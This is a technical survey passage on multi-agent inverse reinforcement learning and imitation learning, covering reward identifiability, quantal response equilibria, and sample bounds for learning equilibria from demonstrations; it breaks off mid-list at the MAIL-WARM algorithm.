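A neural network learns features $\Phi$ that all agents share, and each agent has its own weights $w_i$. A second network, $\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)$, predicts the discounted total of each feature after agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, averaged over the other agents' behaviour. The value of the action is $\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)\cdot w_i$.

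Two losses train these parts, and both use only recorded data. One requires the recorded action to have a higher value than alternatives drawn at random. The other requires the predictions to be consistent over time, so that the predicted total at one step equals the features of the next state plus the discounted total from there:

$$\bar\Psi_i(s_t,a_{i,t})\approx\Phi(s_{t+1})+\gamma\,\bar\Psi_i(s_{t+1},a_{i,t+1}).$$

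The recording contains the other agents' actions and the next state, so the method does not need a model of the environment or of the opponents.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with both MA-AIRL and MAMQL on three games with discrete actions. In Simple Spread, two agents cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, an adversary tries to keep another agent from its target. Each cell gives the average return, followed by the Pearson correlation between the learned and true rewards:

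| Method | Spread | Push, adversary | Push, other agent | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-AIRL | −22.1 (0.64) | −0.04 (0.18) | −7.89 (0.58) | 0.52 (0.23) |
| MAMQL | −28.1 (−0.14) | 0.47 (0.08) | −7.44 (0.00) | 2.59 (0.14) |
| MA-UITD | −21.8 (0.94) | 0.59 (0.56) | −7.32 (0.85) | 2.95 (0.71) |
| Expert | −21.6 | 0.72 | −7.23 | 3.58 |

MA-UITD was best on every measure here, without playing the games during training. MAMQL's policies were good in Push and Gems, but its rewards were almost unrelated to the true ones, which shows that a method can imitate well without recovering the reward. The correlation of 0.94 in Spread is partly due to the inputs, because the reward network received the distances between agents and landmarks, which are close to what the true reward measures. The other methods had the same information.

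Results with continuous actions were weaker. The policies beat the experts in Gems, scoring 3.98 to the experts' 3.34, but in Push the adversary scored −2.29 to the expert's −0.06. In Spread the Pearson correlation was 0.83, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.39. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low Spearman correlations to the many steps with nearly equal rewards, where small errors change the ranking.

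The random alternatives may also contribute. With continuous actions, the method draws them from the agent's own actions at other times. On its own, the loss then trains the network to estimate how much more common an action is in a given state than overall. Suppose, for simplicity, that a mouse turns left 80% of the time at one spot and 40% of the time overall. The learned values would imply that it turns left there 86% of the time. Drawing the alternatives uniformly would remove this bias.

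Finally, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to five pairs of mice in a foraging task, in which both animals had to reach the same zone to get a reward. One mouse in each pair had become a leader and the other a follower. The inferred rewards of the leaders depended mainly on their own position, while those of the followers rose steeply when the partner was near. At the short distance tested, the difference was statistically significant ($P=0.026$), though with only five pairs.

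This result cannot be checked against a true reward, and it depends on which features the model could use. Zhang and colleagues modeled each mouse's reward as a sum of three parts: its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The mice were actually rewarded when both were in the right zone together, which such a sum cannot exactly represent. The followers may value being close to their partners, or closeness may be the nearest substitute the model had for both mice being in the right zone at the same time.

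## Which rewards the behaviour can determine

In the earlier duopoly, the observer knew that the price was 12 minus total output, and so could infer a cost of 3 from outputs of 3 per firm. Suppose instead that the observer records outputs but not prices, and knows neither the intercept $a$ nor the cost $c$. Each firm produces $(a-c)/3$ in equilibrium, so every pair with $a-c=9$ fits the data, and more data of the same kind would not narrow down the pairs.

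Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to predict. Suppose the government starts taking half of each firm's revenue. A firm then keeps half the price of each unit but still pays the full cost, so each firm's equilibrium output becomes $(a-2c)/3$. Both $a=12$, $c=3$ and $a=15$, $c=6$ fit the observed output of 3 per firm, but output falls to 2 under the first pair and to 1 under the second.

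A tax of 3 per unit has the same effect as raising the cost by 3. Output becomes $(a-c-3)/3$, which is 2 for every pair $(a, c)$ that fits the firms' behaviour. That behaviour therefore determines the effect of this tax but not that of the revenue tax.

### One equilibrium, many games

Constant rewards fit any behaviour. Even with those excluded, behaviour doesn't determine the rewards, because an equilibrium shows only how each player responds to what the others actually do.

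Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and catching a stag requires both hunters. If an observer sees both hunt stag, the payoffs only have to give each hunter at least as much for hunting stag as for hunting hare when the other hunts stag. All three of these games meet this requirement. The numbers are one hunter's payoffs, and the last column lists the equilibria in which neither hunter randomises.

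| Game | Both hunt stag | Hunts stag alone | Hunts hare alone | Both hunt hare | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both stag, or both hare |
| Alternative A | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Both stag |
| Alternative B | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 | Both stag, or one of each |

In alternative A, hunting stag is best whatever the other hunter does. In alternative B, the hunters can settle on opposite choices, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

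Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set of a Markov game as all the reward functions under which the observed profile is a Nash equilibrium from every state. Suppose the observed policies involve no randomness. For joint actions in which all the other players follow their observed policies, player $i$'s reward must have the form

$$R_i(s,a)=V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')-A_i(s,a).$$

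Here $V_i$ can be any function of the state, which is the shaping ambiguity again. $A_i$ is what player $i$ would lose by making a mistake. It is zero if the player also follows its observed policy and can be any non-negative number otherwise.

If any other player departs from its observed policy, the reward can take any value. (Freihaut and Ramponi's printed formula sets $A_i$ to zero in this case, which would exclude all three games in the table, but their examples treat these rewards as unrestricted.) With two players, ten states and four actions each, a player's reward function has 160 entries, and the equilibrium does not restrict 120 of them.

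This freedom can do harm when someone trains new agents on an inferred reward. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which two players each choose between two actions. If their choices match, both earn 1 at every later step; otherwise they earn nothing. The observed players both choose the first action. Under one of the feasible rewards, choosing different actions is also an equilibrium, so agents trained on that reward may fail to match. If they do, either agent would gain 11 or 12 in the true game by switching when $\gamma=0.9$, and more than 100 when $\gamma=0.99$.

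Freihaut and Ramponi state this result for any method that picks a non-constant feasible reward, but their construction shows only that a bad choice exists. A method could give each player 1 for its observed action and 0 otherwise. The observed profile would then be the only equilibrium, and new agents would reproduce it. But this reward contains no information about why the players acted as they did. If the game changed, agents trained on it would keep choosing the same actions regardless of the consequences.

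### What noisy play reveals

If a player never takes an action, the observer learns only that the action is no better than the ones the player does take. If players make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more reward, the observer can also learn from the frequencies of their actions how much worse each action is.

Freihaut and Ramponi therefore consider entropy-regularised Markov games, which add a bonus for randomness to each player's reward. The size of the bonus is $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ means more random play, the opposite of its meaning in the work of Yu and colleagues. An equilibrium of such a game is a quantal response equilibrium. With two players whose policies are $\mu$ and $\nu$, the first player's policy satisfies

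$$\mu(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac1\lambda\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b)\Big),$$

where $Q$ is the long-run value of a joint action to that player. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)R(s,a,b)=\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)V(s').$$

A reward function is feasible if and only if it satisfies this equation for some $V$. The left side is an average over the opponent's actions, so the behaviour restricts only that average. In the example with ten states and four actions per player, there are 40 equations for 160 rewards and 10 unknown values of $V$, which leaves 130 degrees of freedom.

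In an earlier version of the paper, Freihaut and Ramponi apply the idea to the original Stag Hunt. With $\lambda=2$ for the first hunter and $\lambda=1$ for the second, the first hunts stag about 78% of the time and the second about 89%. (The paper prints 0.5 for the first hunter, but only its reciprocal, 2, fits the other numbers.) Suppose the observer knows both values of $\lambda$ and that the hunters have identical payoffs. The two frequencies then give two equations with two unknowns. Solving them shows that a hunter who hunts stag instead of hare gains 3 if the other hunts stag and loses 1 if the other hunts hare. These values rule out both alternatives in the table.

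Without the assumption of identical payoffs, more than one set of payoffs again fits the behaviour. Suppose hunting stag is worth 2.58 more than hunting hare to the first hunter and 2.14 more to the second, whatever the other does. These payoffs produce the same frequencies as the original game. But if the hunters stopped making mistakes, both hunting hare would be an equilibrium of the original game and not of this one.

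Even a game with the opposite incentives fits the behaviour. When the other hunter hunts stag, each hunter loses 1 by hunting stag rather than hare. When the other hunts hare, the first hunter gains about 33 by hunting stag and the second gains about 14. A limit on the size of payoffs would exclude this game.

In simulations of simple games, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards inferred from noisy play correlated better with the true rewards than those inferred from a Nash equilibrium. The rewards inferred from noisy play also created no new equilibria in which no player randomises. These results are encouraging, but counting new equilibria misses the ones that disappear, as in the game where hunting stag is always better.

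### When the equilibrium is unique

Freihaut and Ramponi give a second reason for the entropy bonus, though it holds only for some games. They say the bonus leaves the game with a single equilibrium, so agents trained on the inferred reward cannot settle on a different one.

They cite *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021), which proves that the quantal response equilibrium is unique in weighted zero-sum polymatrix games if every player has a positive $\lambda$. Such games are networks of two-player games in which some weighted sum of all players' payoffs is always zero. For games in general, the paper proves only that at least one quantal response equilibrium exists.

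A short proof in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) makes clear why the zero-sum condition matters. If $p$ and $q$ are both quantal response equilibria of a one-step game, then

$$\lambda\sum_i\big[D(p_i\|q_i)+D(q_i\|p_i)\big]=\sum_i\big\langle p_i-q_i,\;v_i(p)-v_i(q)\big\rangle,$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $v_i(p)$ lists the expected payoffs of player $i$'s actions when the others play $p$. The left side is positive unless $p=q$. In these zero-sum games the right side is always zero, so there cannot be two equilibria. In a coordination game it can be positive, because a change by one player can make a matching change worthwhile for another. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) finds bifurcations in the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes, meaning that quantal response equilibria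 appear or vanish as the amount of randomness changes.

The crossing has three equilibria at $\lambda=1$. In one, the first driver goes 95% of the time and the second almost never does. In another, the roles are reversed, and in the third, each driver goes 28% of the time. The equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique once $\lambda$ exceeds 3.5, but the drivers are then very erratic. At $\lambda=4$, each goes about 37% of the time and they collide at 14% of crossings.

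The description of the feasible rewards still holds in such games, because it requires only that the observed policies form an equilibrium. But agents trained on the inferred rewards may reach a different equilibrium from the one observed, even if the rewards are exactly right.

### Samples for a Markov game

In practice, the learner has to estimate the players' policies and the transition probabilities from samples. Freihaut and Ramponi assume a generative model, which lets the learner draw samples from any state and joint action it chooses. For entropy-regularised games with two players, they bound the number of samples by

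$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S||A||B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2\,\Delta^4},$$

up to constants and logarithms. $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of states and of each player's actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta$ is the lowest probability with which either player takes any action. With ten states, two actions each, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the formula gives about 3.2 billion samples. For a Nash equilibrium without randomness, the same formula without $\Delta$ applies and gives 324,000.

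Rare actions make the reward harder to estimate because the reward formula contains the logarithm of one player's action probability and, when solved for a single reward, divides by the other player's. The formula probably leaves out a term, because it gives zero at $\gamma=0$, where the learner would still have to estimate the policies.

The accuracy $\epsilon$ applies to the whole set. For every reward function in the true feasible set, the estimated set must contain one at whose equilibria no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating, with gains measured under the true-set reward. The same must hold in the other direction. A perfect estimate therefore still includes rewards that might lead new agents to mismatch in Freihaut and Ramponi's example.

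### Estimating every possible payoff table

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of observations needed to estimate the whole feasible set in two-player, one-step games. Each player has $n$ actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, and the learner observes only the actions.

They measure the error with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any payoff table in either the true or the estimated set to the nearest table in the other set. The distance between two tables is the largest difference in any entry. Measuring in both directions prevents a learner from succeeding without any data. Otherwise, it could return every possible table if only the true tables needed an estimated table nearby, or a single table of zeros if only the estimated tables needed a true one nearby.

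When the players are at an exact Nash equilibrium, no number of observations is enough in general. Suppose the second driver at the crossing always waits. If the first driver always goes, the reward for going must be at least as high as the reward for waiting. But if the first driver waits once in a thousand crossings, the two rewards must be equal, because players in an exact equilibrium randomise only between equally good actions. A table that gives 1 for going and −1 for waiting fits the first case, but it is at least 1 away from every table that fits the second, however rarely the driver waits. Yet a record of 100 crossings would be identical in both cases 90% of the time.

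Barbara and colleagues avoid this by assuming that players take every action they use with probability at least $\pi_{\min}$. An error of at most $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, then requires a number of observations of order

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\frac{1}{1-\pi_{\min}}}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the number of samples needed to find out which actions the players use, and the second is the number needed to estimate how often they use them. With ten actions, $\pi_{\min}=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the total is about 1,600, ignoring constants. No method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. A simple method achieves this rate. It counts how often each player takes each action and returns a list of linear inequalities describing all the payoffs under which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

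The jump disappears if the players are only at an approximate equilibrium, in which each could gain up to $\alpha$ by deviating. A driver who waits with probability $\pi$ then loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so waiting can be worse than going by up to $\alpha/\pi$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\pi=0.001$, that limit is 10, but payoffs between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so the occasional wait no longer restricts them.

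The number of observations becomes of order

$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,\alpha}$$

when $\epsilon$ is small, which is about 130,000 in the same example with $\alpha=0.01$. A small $\alpha$ is expensive because the limit $\alpha/\pi$ is very sensitive to the probabilities of rare actions. A simpler proof would give $\alpha^2$ in the denominator. Barbara and colleagues improve on it by showing that the error depends on groups of actions whose total probability is at most $\alpha/2$, and the observed frequencies of such rare actions vary little.

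An analyst who believes the players are at an exact equilibrium, but doesn't know $\pi_{\min}$, can still estimate the set for some positive $\alpha$. This set contains the true payoffs, along with others that fit the behaviour less well.

### Ways to narrow the set

The most common way to narrow the possible rewards is to assume a payoff formula with few parameters. In the duopoly, assuming an intercept of 12 gives a unique cost estimate of 3. But if the true intercept is 15, the true cost is 6, and the mistake cannot be detected from the data because exploitability is still zero. Even a correct formula may leave several possible answers, as in the linear Fisher markets.

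A formula can also be combined with an assumption about noise. *What game are we playing?* (2018) notes that payoffs are not identifiable in general, but its method recovers the true ones in several classes of parametrised games by assuming quantal responses. According to Freihaut and Ramponi, Liao and colleagues showed in 2025 that the parameters are unique in zero-sum games with an entropy bonus and payoffs linear in known features, if the features meet a rank condition. Roughly, this means that the features vary enough to separate the parameters' effects. The noise assumption also has to fix $\lambda$ to determine the scale of the payoffs, because doubling both $\lambda$ and every payoff leaves the behaviour unchanged.

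Another option is to regularise the rewards themselves by choosing the feasible reward that is smallest or simplest in some sense. In the duopoly, the non-negative pair with the smallest sum of squares is $a=9$ and $c=0$. With no costs, the revenue tax has no effect, so this rule predicts that each firm will go on producing 3. This prediction depends on a preference for small numbers that is unrelated to the firms.

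Data from a second environment add information instead. If the observer sees the firms cut their outputs to 2 after the revenue tax, then $a-2c=6$. Together with $a-c=9$, this gives $a=12$ and $c=3$. However, such data may not exist, and the payoffs have to stay the same while the environment changes.

In a game, a new opponent can serve as a new environment. Suppose the first hunter meets a partner who hunts stag only a quarter of the time. With the original payoffs, the hunter would now hunt stag half the time. If hunting stag were always worth 2.58 more, the hunter would still hunt stag 78% of the time.

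Freihaut and Ramponi prove that observing a player against two opponents can determine the player's average reward up to a constant, provided that the opponents change the transitions enough to satisfy a rank condition. But the average reward must also be the same against both opponents, which is unlikely if it depends on what they do. They prove a similar result for rewards that are the sum of one part for each player's action. In a one-step game, rewards of that form would remove the strategic problem, because a player's best action would never depend on the opponent's.

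Imperfect demonstrations can also narrow the set of feasible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies a single-agent problem with several demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far it is from optimal. Each demonstrator rules out the rewards under which it would exceed its limit, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the feasible set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below the share of its time spent on state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators did not cover, divided by the number of pairs already covered. With 50 pairs covered and 20% of the time spent on new ones, this guarantee requires a limit below 0.004, on a scale where all the rewards add up to one. No number of demonstrators can rule out a constant reward, so Kim and colleagues still need a way to choose among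 the remaining rewards.

The analyst can also report the whole set. Barbara and colleagues favour this because it postpones the choice until the analyst knows what the payoffs are for, and perhaps more about the game, such as whether it is symmetric. In the duopoly, the set implies an output of exactly 2 per firm under the unit tax and anything from 0 to 3 under the revenue tax. If the analyst learns that the cost is between 2 and 4, the range under the revenue tax narrows to 1.67–2.33.

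A range of rewards is useful for judging a tax, but ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single reward. Anyone training agents still has to choose one, and Barbara and colleagues point out that this procedure has no guarantee without further restrictions, such as a unique equilibrium.

### Comparing assumptions about drivers

Small changes in the assumed behaviour can greatly change the predictions made from the same payoffs. LBR-ML, a method in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, uses the same noisy reply rule as Yu and colleagues, but all the players revise their actions at once instead of taking turns. At the crossing, with the rule's rationality parameter at 1, drivers who revise in turn almost never collide, while drivers who revise simultaneously collide at 24% of crossings, because when both are waiting, both usually decide to go.

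The study compares LBR-ML with two methods that assume a correlated equilibrium, ICE and CE-ML. ICE looks for payoffs under which the observed frequencies are approximately a correlated equilibrium. CE-ML uses the fact that every correlated equilibrium of a coordination game with two players and two actions each is a mixture of five extreme ones, and fits the mixture and the payoffs together by maximum likelihood.

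The first test was a simple game of going or waiting, and the other three used a traffic simulator. The table gives the average error in the payoff weights for the first two tests, which had 2,000 observations each, and the share of actions predicted correctly for the last two, which had 500 each.

| Test | ICE | CE-ML | LBR-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-or-wait game | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.131 |
| Simulated traffic | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
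| Traffic with signals to drivers | 41.8% | 86.4% | not reported |
| Traffic without coordination | not reported | not reported | 72.6% |

CE-ML did best in the first three tests, but the actions in all three came from a correlated equilibrium, as CE-ML assumes. In the go-or-wait game, the true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one player and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. Guessing 0.5 for every weight would give an error of 0.15, so ICE and LBR-ML learned very little.

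CE-ML also faces the ambiguity inherent in this problem. A single game with four outcomes provides only three independent frequencies, but the method has to fit four independent mixture weights as well as the payoffs, so many combinations of weights and payoffs can fit equally well. In the traffic simulator, speeds and distances change the payoffs from one encounter to the next, which gives the methods more information and may partly explain the smaller errors.

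The last two tests don't show which assumption suits real drivers. LBR-ML could not have reproduced the signalled coordination, because the two drivers' actions are independent in its long-run distribution. For the test without coordination, the study reports accuracy only for LBR-ML, on the grounds that the other methods' assumptions no longer hold. But CE-ML's fit there put all its weight on the extreme point where the drivers randomise independently, so it might have predicted about as well as LBR-ML. LBR-ML had the same accuracy whether the drivers' rationality parameters were fixed at 1 or fitted to the data, although the fitted version matched the frequencies of joint actions more closely.

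## How many demonstrations an equilibrium requires

Someone who only wants agents that behave like the experts can copy the recorded behaviour without choosing a reward. But even a perfect copy may not be an equilibrium if the demonstrations leave out some states. The number a learner needs therefore depends on which states they cover, and in some games no number is enough. (The sample counts in the previous section were for estimating rewards, and the count in Theorem 5.2 of Goktas and colleagues only keeps their objective accurate.)

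### The value gap and the regret gap

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, use the example of a navigation app that recommends routes to drivers. A new version of the app learns from the recommendations of the old one, which serves as the expert. If drivers always do as the app recommends, all that matters is whether the new version leaves any of them worse off. The value gap is the largest loss to any driver,

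$$\max_i\big[V_i(\pi_E)-V_i(\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the behaviour under the old recommendations and $\pi$ the behaviour under the new ones.

Drivers can also ignore the app. Let $\phi_i$ be a deviation, a rule for what driver $i$ does in each state after each recommendation, and let $V_i(\phi_i,\pi)$ be that driver's return if everyone else follows $\pi$. The most that any one driver could gain is

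$$R(\pi)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big[V_i(\phi_i,\pi)-V_i(\pi)\big],$$

and the regret gap is $R(\pi)-R(\pi_E)$. Like the Nash gap, $R$ is the largest single gain and not the sum. If it is zero, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, or a Nash equilibrium if the app chooses each driver's recommendation independently.

The regret gap and the value gap are equal when there is only one agent. The best achievable return doesn't depend on the agent's current behavior, so its regret rises by as much as its return falls. The gaps can differ when there are several agents. If the expert drivers at the crossing settle on "first goes, second waits" and the learners settle on the opposite, both profiles have zero regret, so the regret gap is zero. But the first driver gets 1 instead of 3, so the value gap is 2.

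A small value gap can also hide a large regret gap. Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts:

$$V_i(\phi_i,\pi)-V_i(\pi)=\underbrace{V_i(\phi_i,\pi)-V_i(\phi_i,\pi_E)}_{\text{replies to the deviation}}+\underbrace{V_i(\phi_i,\pi_E)-V_i(\pi_E)}_{\text{experts' regret}}+\underbrace{V_i(\pi_E)-V_i(\pi)}_{\text{value gap}}.$$

The learner cannot change the experts' regret, and good imitation makes the value gap small. The replies to the deviation are harder to control because they depend on how the other players act in the states it leads to. A one-step game has no later states, so a learner that copies the experts' joint behaviour exactly has the same regret as they do. In longer games, a learner can match the demonstrations exactly and still have much higher regret than the experts.

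### A perfect copy that is not an equilibrium

Theorem 4.3 of Tang and colleagues describes a game with $H$ steps in which two players share every reward. Each has three actions, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$.

- At the start, if both play $a_1$, they follow a path with no rewards. If the first player switches to $a_2$, they reach a junction instead.
- At the junction, if the first plays $a_2$ and the second plays $a_1$, they enter a path that pays 1 at each of the remaining $H-2$ steps. If the second plays $a_3$, the first cannot get them onto that path.

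The experts both play $a_1$ at the start, and both would play $a_3$ at the junction. The first expert gains nothing by going to the junction, so this is an equilibrium with zero regret. The learners also play $a_1$ at the start, but they have never seen the junction and would both play $a_1$ there. The first player can switch to $a_2$ in both places and collect $H-2$. In a game with 100 steps, the regret gap is 98, even though the learners' occupancy measure matches the experts'. More demonstrations would not help, since none of them would show the junction.

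Any method that stops once the occupancy measures match, as MAGAIL does, could return this policy. Matching only how often each state is visited is weaker still. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-state game in which the experts visit every state equally often, earning an average of 2/3 per step. Players who choose mismatched actions also visit the states equally often, but the second player then earns −1 per step. The Nash gap is at least $\frac{5/3}{1-\gamma}$, or about 17 at $\gamma=0.9$. A learner that sees only the states can therefore end up far from equilibrium even when the demonstrations cover every state.

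Algorithm 3 of Goktas and colleagues penalises exploitability, but it measures it under the rewards it has learned. In the game with the junction, suppose those rewards are 1 per step on the experts' path and 0 elsewhere. Neither player could then gain by leaving the path, so the faulty copy is an equilibrium under the learned rewards. It also reproduces the record exactly, so it is a simulacrum, but its true regret is still 98. The exploitability term would exclude this policy if the observer knew the true rewards, or if the reward formula were restrictive enough to determine the rewards on the path nobody took.

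Tang and colleagues also object that an equilibrium under a recovered reward need not be one under the true reward, as in Freihaut and Ramponi's example of players who fail to match. Algorithm 3 is less prone to this problem than methods that accept any equilibrium of the recovered reward, because its policies must also reproduce the recorded behavior.

### MALICE and BLADES

To bound the regret gap, a learner needs some information about what the experts would do after a deviation. Tang and colleagues consider two sources of it. The first is full coverage, meaning that the experts visit every state at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time. Let $\ell$ be the average difference between the learner's and the experts' action probabilities in the states the experts visit. Let $u$ be the most that one joint action can change a player's return if the experts then play on, possibly with one player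 still deviating. Behavioural cloning of the joint policy has a regret gap of order

$$\frac{\ell\,u\,H}{\beta}.$$

With $\ell=0.001$, $u=5$, $H=100$ and $\beta=0.01$, the bound is 50. An unrecoverable crash makes $u$ as large as $H$, which makes the bound correspondingly worse.

Inverse reinforcement learning with a simulator has a bound of the same order. For a single agent, a simulator reduces the value gap from order $\ell H^2$ to order $\ell H$, here from 10 to 0.1, because the learner can practise in the states its own mistakes lead to. A simulator does not help with regret in the same way, because the learner can use it to find where a deviation leads but not what the experts would do there.

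MALICE, one of two algorithms that Tang and colleagues propose, removes the factor $1/\beta$ by reweighting the demonstrations. In each round it simulates every possible deviation from the current policy and records how often each one visits each state. If a deviation visits a state 20 times as often as the experts did, the learner's errors in that state count 20 times as much. The algorithm then refits the policy to reduce the error under the worst deviation.

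BLADES, the other algorithm, does not need the coverage assumption but requires experts who can answer questions. It also simulates every deviation, then asks the experts what they would do in the states those deviations reach and adds their answers to the training data.

Both have a regret gap of order $\ell uH$, or 0.5 in the example, but $\ell$ is now the error under the worst deviation, which is harder to make small. The weights in MALICE can be as large as $1/\beta$, so its result may depend heavily on a few demonstrations of rare states. Poor coverage still matters, but now because it increases the amount of data needed to reach a given $\ell$. Tang and colleagues do not calculate that amount.

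Simulating every deviation is also infeasible in all but tiny games. A deviation assigns an action to each combination of state and recommendation, so with 72 states and four actions, each player has $4^{288}$ deviations, or about $10^{173}$. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions of both algorithms to future work.

### Counting demonstrations

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, worked out how many demonstrations behavioural cloning needs to find a Nash equilibrium. They focus on two-player zero-sum games with $S$ states and at most $A$ actions per player. What they call the Nash gap adds up both players' gains, so it is the same as exploitability. In small games, cloning just counts how often each expert took each action in each state, and it chooses at random in states that never came up. With $N$ recorded trajectories, the result satisfies

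$$\text{exploitability}\;\le\;\frac{8\,C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\,A\,\log^2(2S/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

$C$ is a concentrability coefficient, which measures how far an exploiter can take play away from the recorded states. The exploiter is a player's best response to the copied opponent, played against the real expert. Each state has a ratio of the exploiter's share of visits to the share in the recordings, and $C$ is the sum of the two players' largest ratios. If an exploiter spends 30% of its time in a state where the experts spent 1%, its largest ratio is at least 30. The bound includes $C$ because copying errors matter in the states an exploiter visits, and these can differ from the states the experts visited, where the data were collected.

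The number of trajectories needed for an exploitability of $\epsilon$ is therefore proportional to $C^2/\epsilon^2$. (The paper's summary table omits the square.) With ten states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$, $\epsilon=1$ and $C=2$, its smallest possible value, the formula gives about 1.8 billion trajectories. Most games probably require far fewer, but the bound still shows what makes cloning harder.

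Unlike the bound of Tang and colleagues, this one allows for states that the experts never visit, provided that the best responses don't visit them either. If the best responses do visit such states, $C$ is infinite. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from a fixed set of recordings, there is a zero-sum game with infinite $C$ in which the method's expected exploitability is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, however many recordings it has.

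This result is stronger than Theorem 4.3 because it holds even if the learner knows all the transition probabilities. In the game with the junction, such a learner could choose actions that lead back towards the experts' path. In the zero-sum game, each joint action in the critical state leads to a different state that the experts never visited, so knowing the transitions doesn't help the learner infer what the experts would do.

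Recordings of several equilibria would cover more states, but such recordings rarely exist. Freihaut and colleagues instead let the learner query an expert for an action in any state it reaches.

### Asking the experts where it matters

Their first algorithm, MAIL-BRO, relies on an oracle that returns a best response to any policy. For each player, an iteration has three steps:

1. Get the opponent's best response to the player's current policy from the oracle.
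2. Play the current policy against that response, and ask the expert for an action in one of the states that come up.
3. Raise the probability of the expert's action in that state.

After $K$ iterations, the algorithm returns the policies from an iteration chosen at random. It needs a number of expert queries of order

$$\frac{S\,A^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^4}.$$

The fourth power comes from two square roots. The average squared difference between the learner and the expert shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, and the bound on exploitability contains the square root of that average.

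The learner queries exactly the states an exploiter would target, so $C$ no longer appears. But computing a best response requires the true rewards, which the learner doesn't have. The oracle would have to be something like a strong opponent who knows the rules and is trying to win.

MURMAIL, the second algorithm, replaces the best response with an opponent who steers play towards states where the learner's policy $\mu$ is most unlike the expert's $\mu_E$. The opponent's reward in a state is the squared distance $\|\mu_E-\mu\|^2$ between the two sets of action probabilities. The learner can estimate it by asking the expert for two actions, $a$ and $a'$, in the same state and computing

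$$\mathbf 1[a=a']-2\mu(a)+\|\mu\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1[a=a']$ is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. If an expert driver goes half the time and the learner a quarter of the time, the average of this estimate is $0.5-1+0.625=0.125$, which is the correct squared distance.

MURMAIL needs no oracle and no true rewards, but it has to train a new opponent for each player in every iteration. There are about $1/\epsilon^4$ iterations, and each training run takes about $1/\epsilon^4$ queries, so the total is of order $1/\epsilon^8$.

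Freihaut and colleagues tested cloning and MURMAIL on the game from their impossibility proof. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and the researchers controlled $C$ by mixing demonstrations of the two. When $C$ was infinite, cloning failed but MURMAIL still reduced exploitability. When $C$ was small, cloning could do better than MURMAIL with the same amount of expert data.

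### MAIL-WARM: exploring first, copying afterwards

The first paper suggested that cloning should work well if each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's, because $C$ is then small for the experts themselves. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) show in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that this is not enough. In their three-state game, the second player first chooses between a quiet state, where nobody scores, and a state where the two play a version of matching pennies that favours the first player. The second expert therefore always chooses the quiet state.

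Suppose that in the coin game the first player wins 4 if both show heads and 1 if both show tails, and loses 1.5 if the coins differ. The first expert would show heads 5/16 of the time and win about 0.22 per round whatever the second player did, so entering the game would be a mistake for the second player. But a copy of the first expert has no data on the coin game. If the copy shows heads half the time, the second player can win 0.25 per round by entering and showing tails every time.

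The relevant coefficient is therefore $C_{\max}$, the largest concentrability over all policies the learner might end up with. Freihaut and colleagues prove that in some games, any method that learns from fixed recordings, including MALICE, needs on the order of $C_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations. It can take about $1/\epsilon^2$ observations of a coin game to distinguish its equilibrium from that of a slightly different one, and the experts play the coin game in only about one of every $C_{\max}$ demonstrations.

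Cloning needs $C_{\max}^2/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations, multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the game. No method that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations can improve on this dependence on $\epsilon$, though another method might still need fewer demonstrations when $C_{\max}$ is large.

For experts who answer queries, the same paper introduces MAIL-WARM, which collects better data before cloning. To copy the second expert, it works as follows:

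1. Let the second expert play its own role throughout, so that the first player faces an ordinary single-agent problem.
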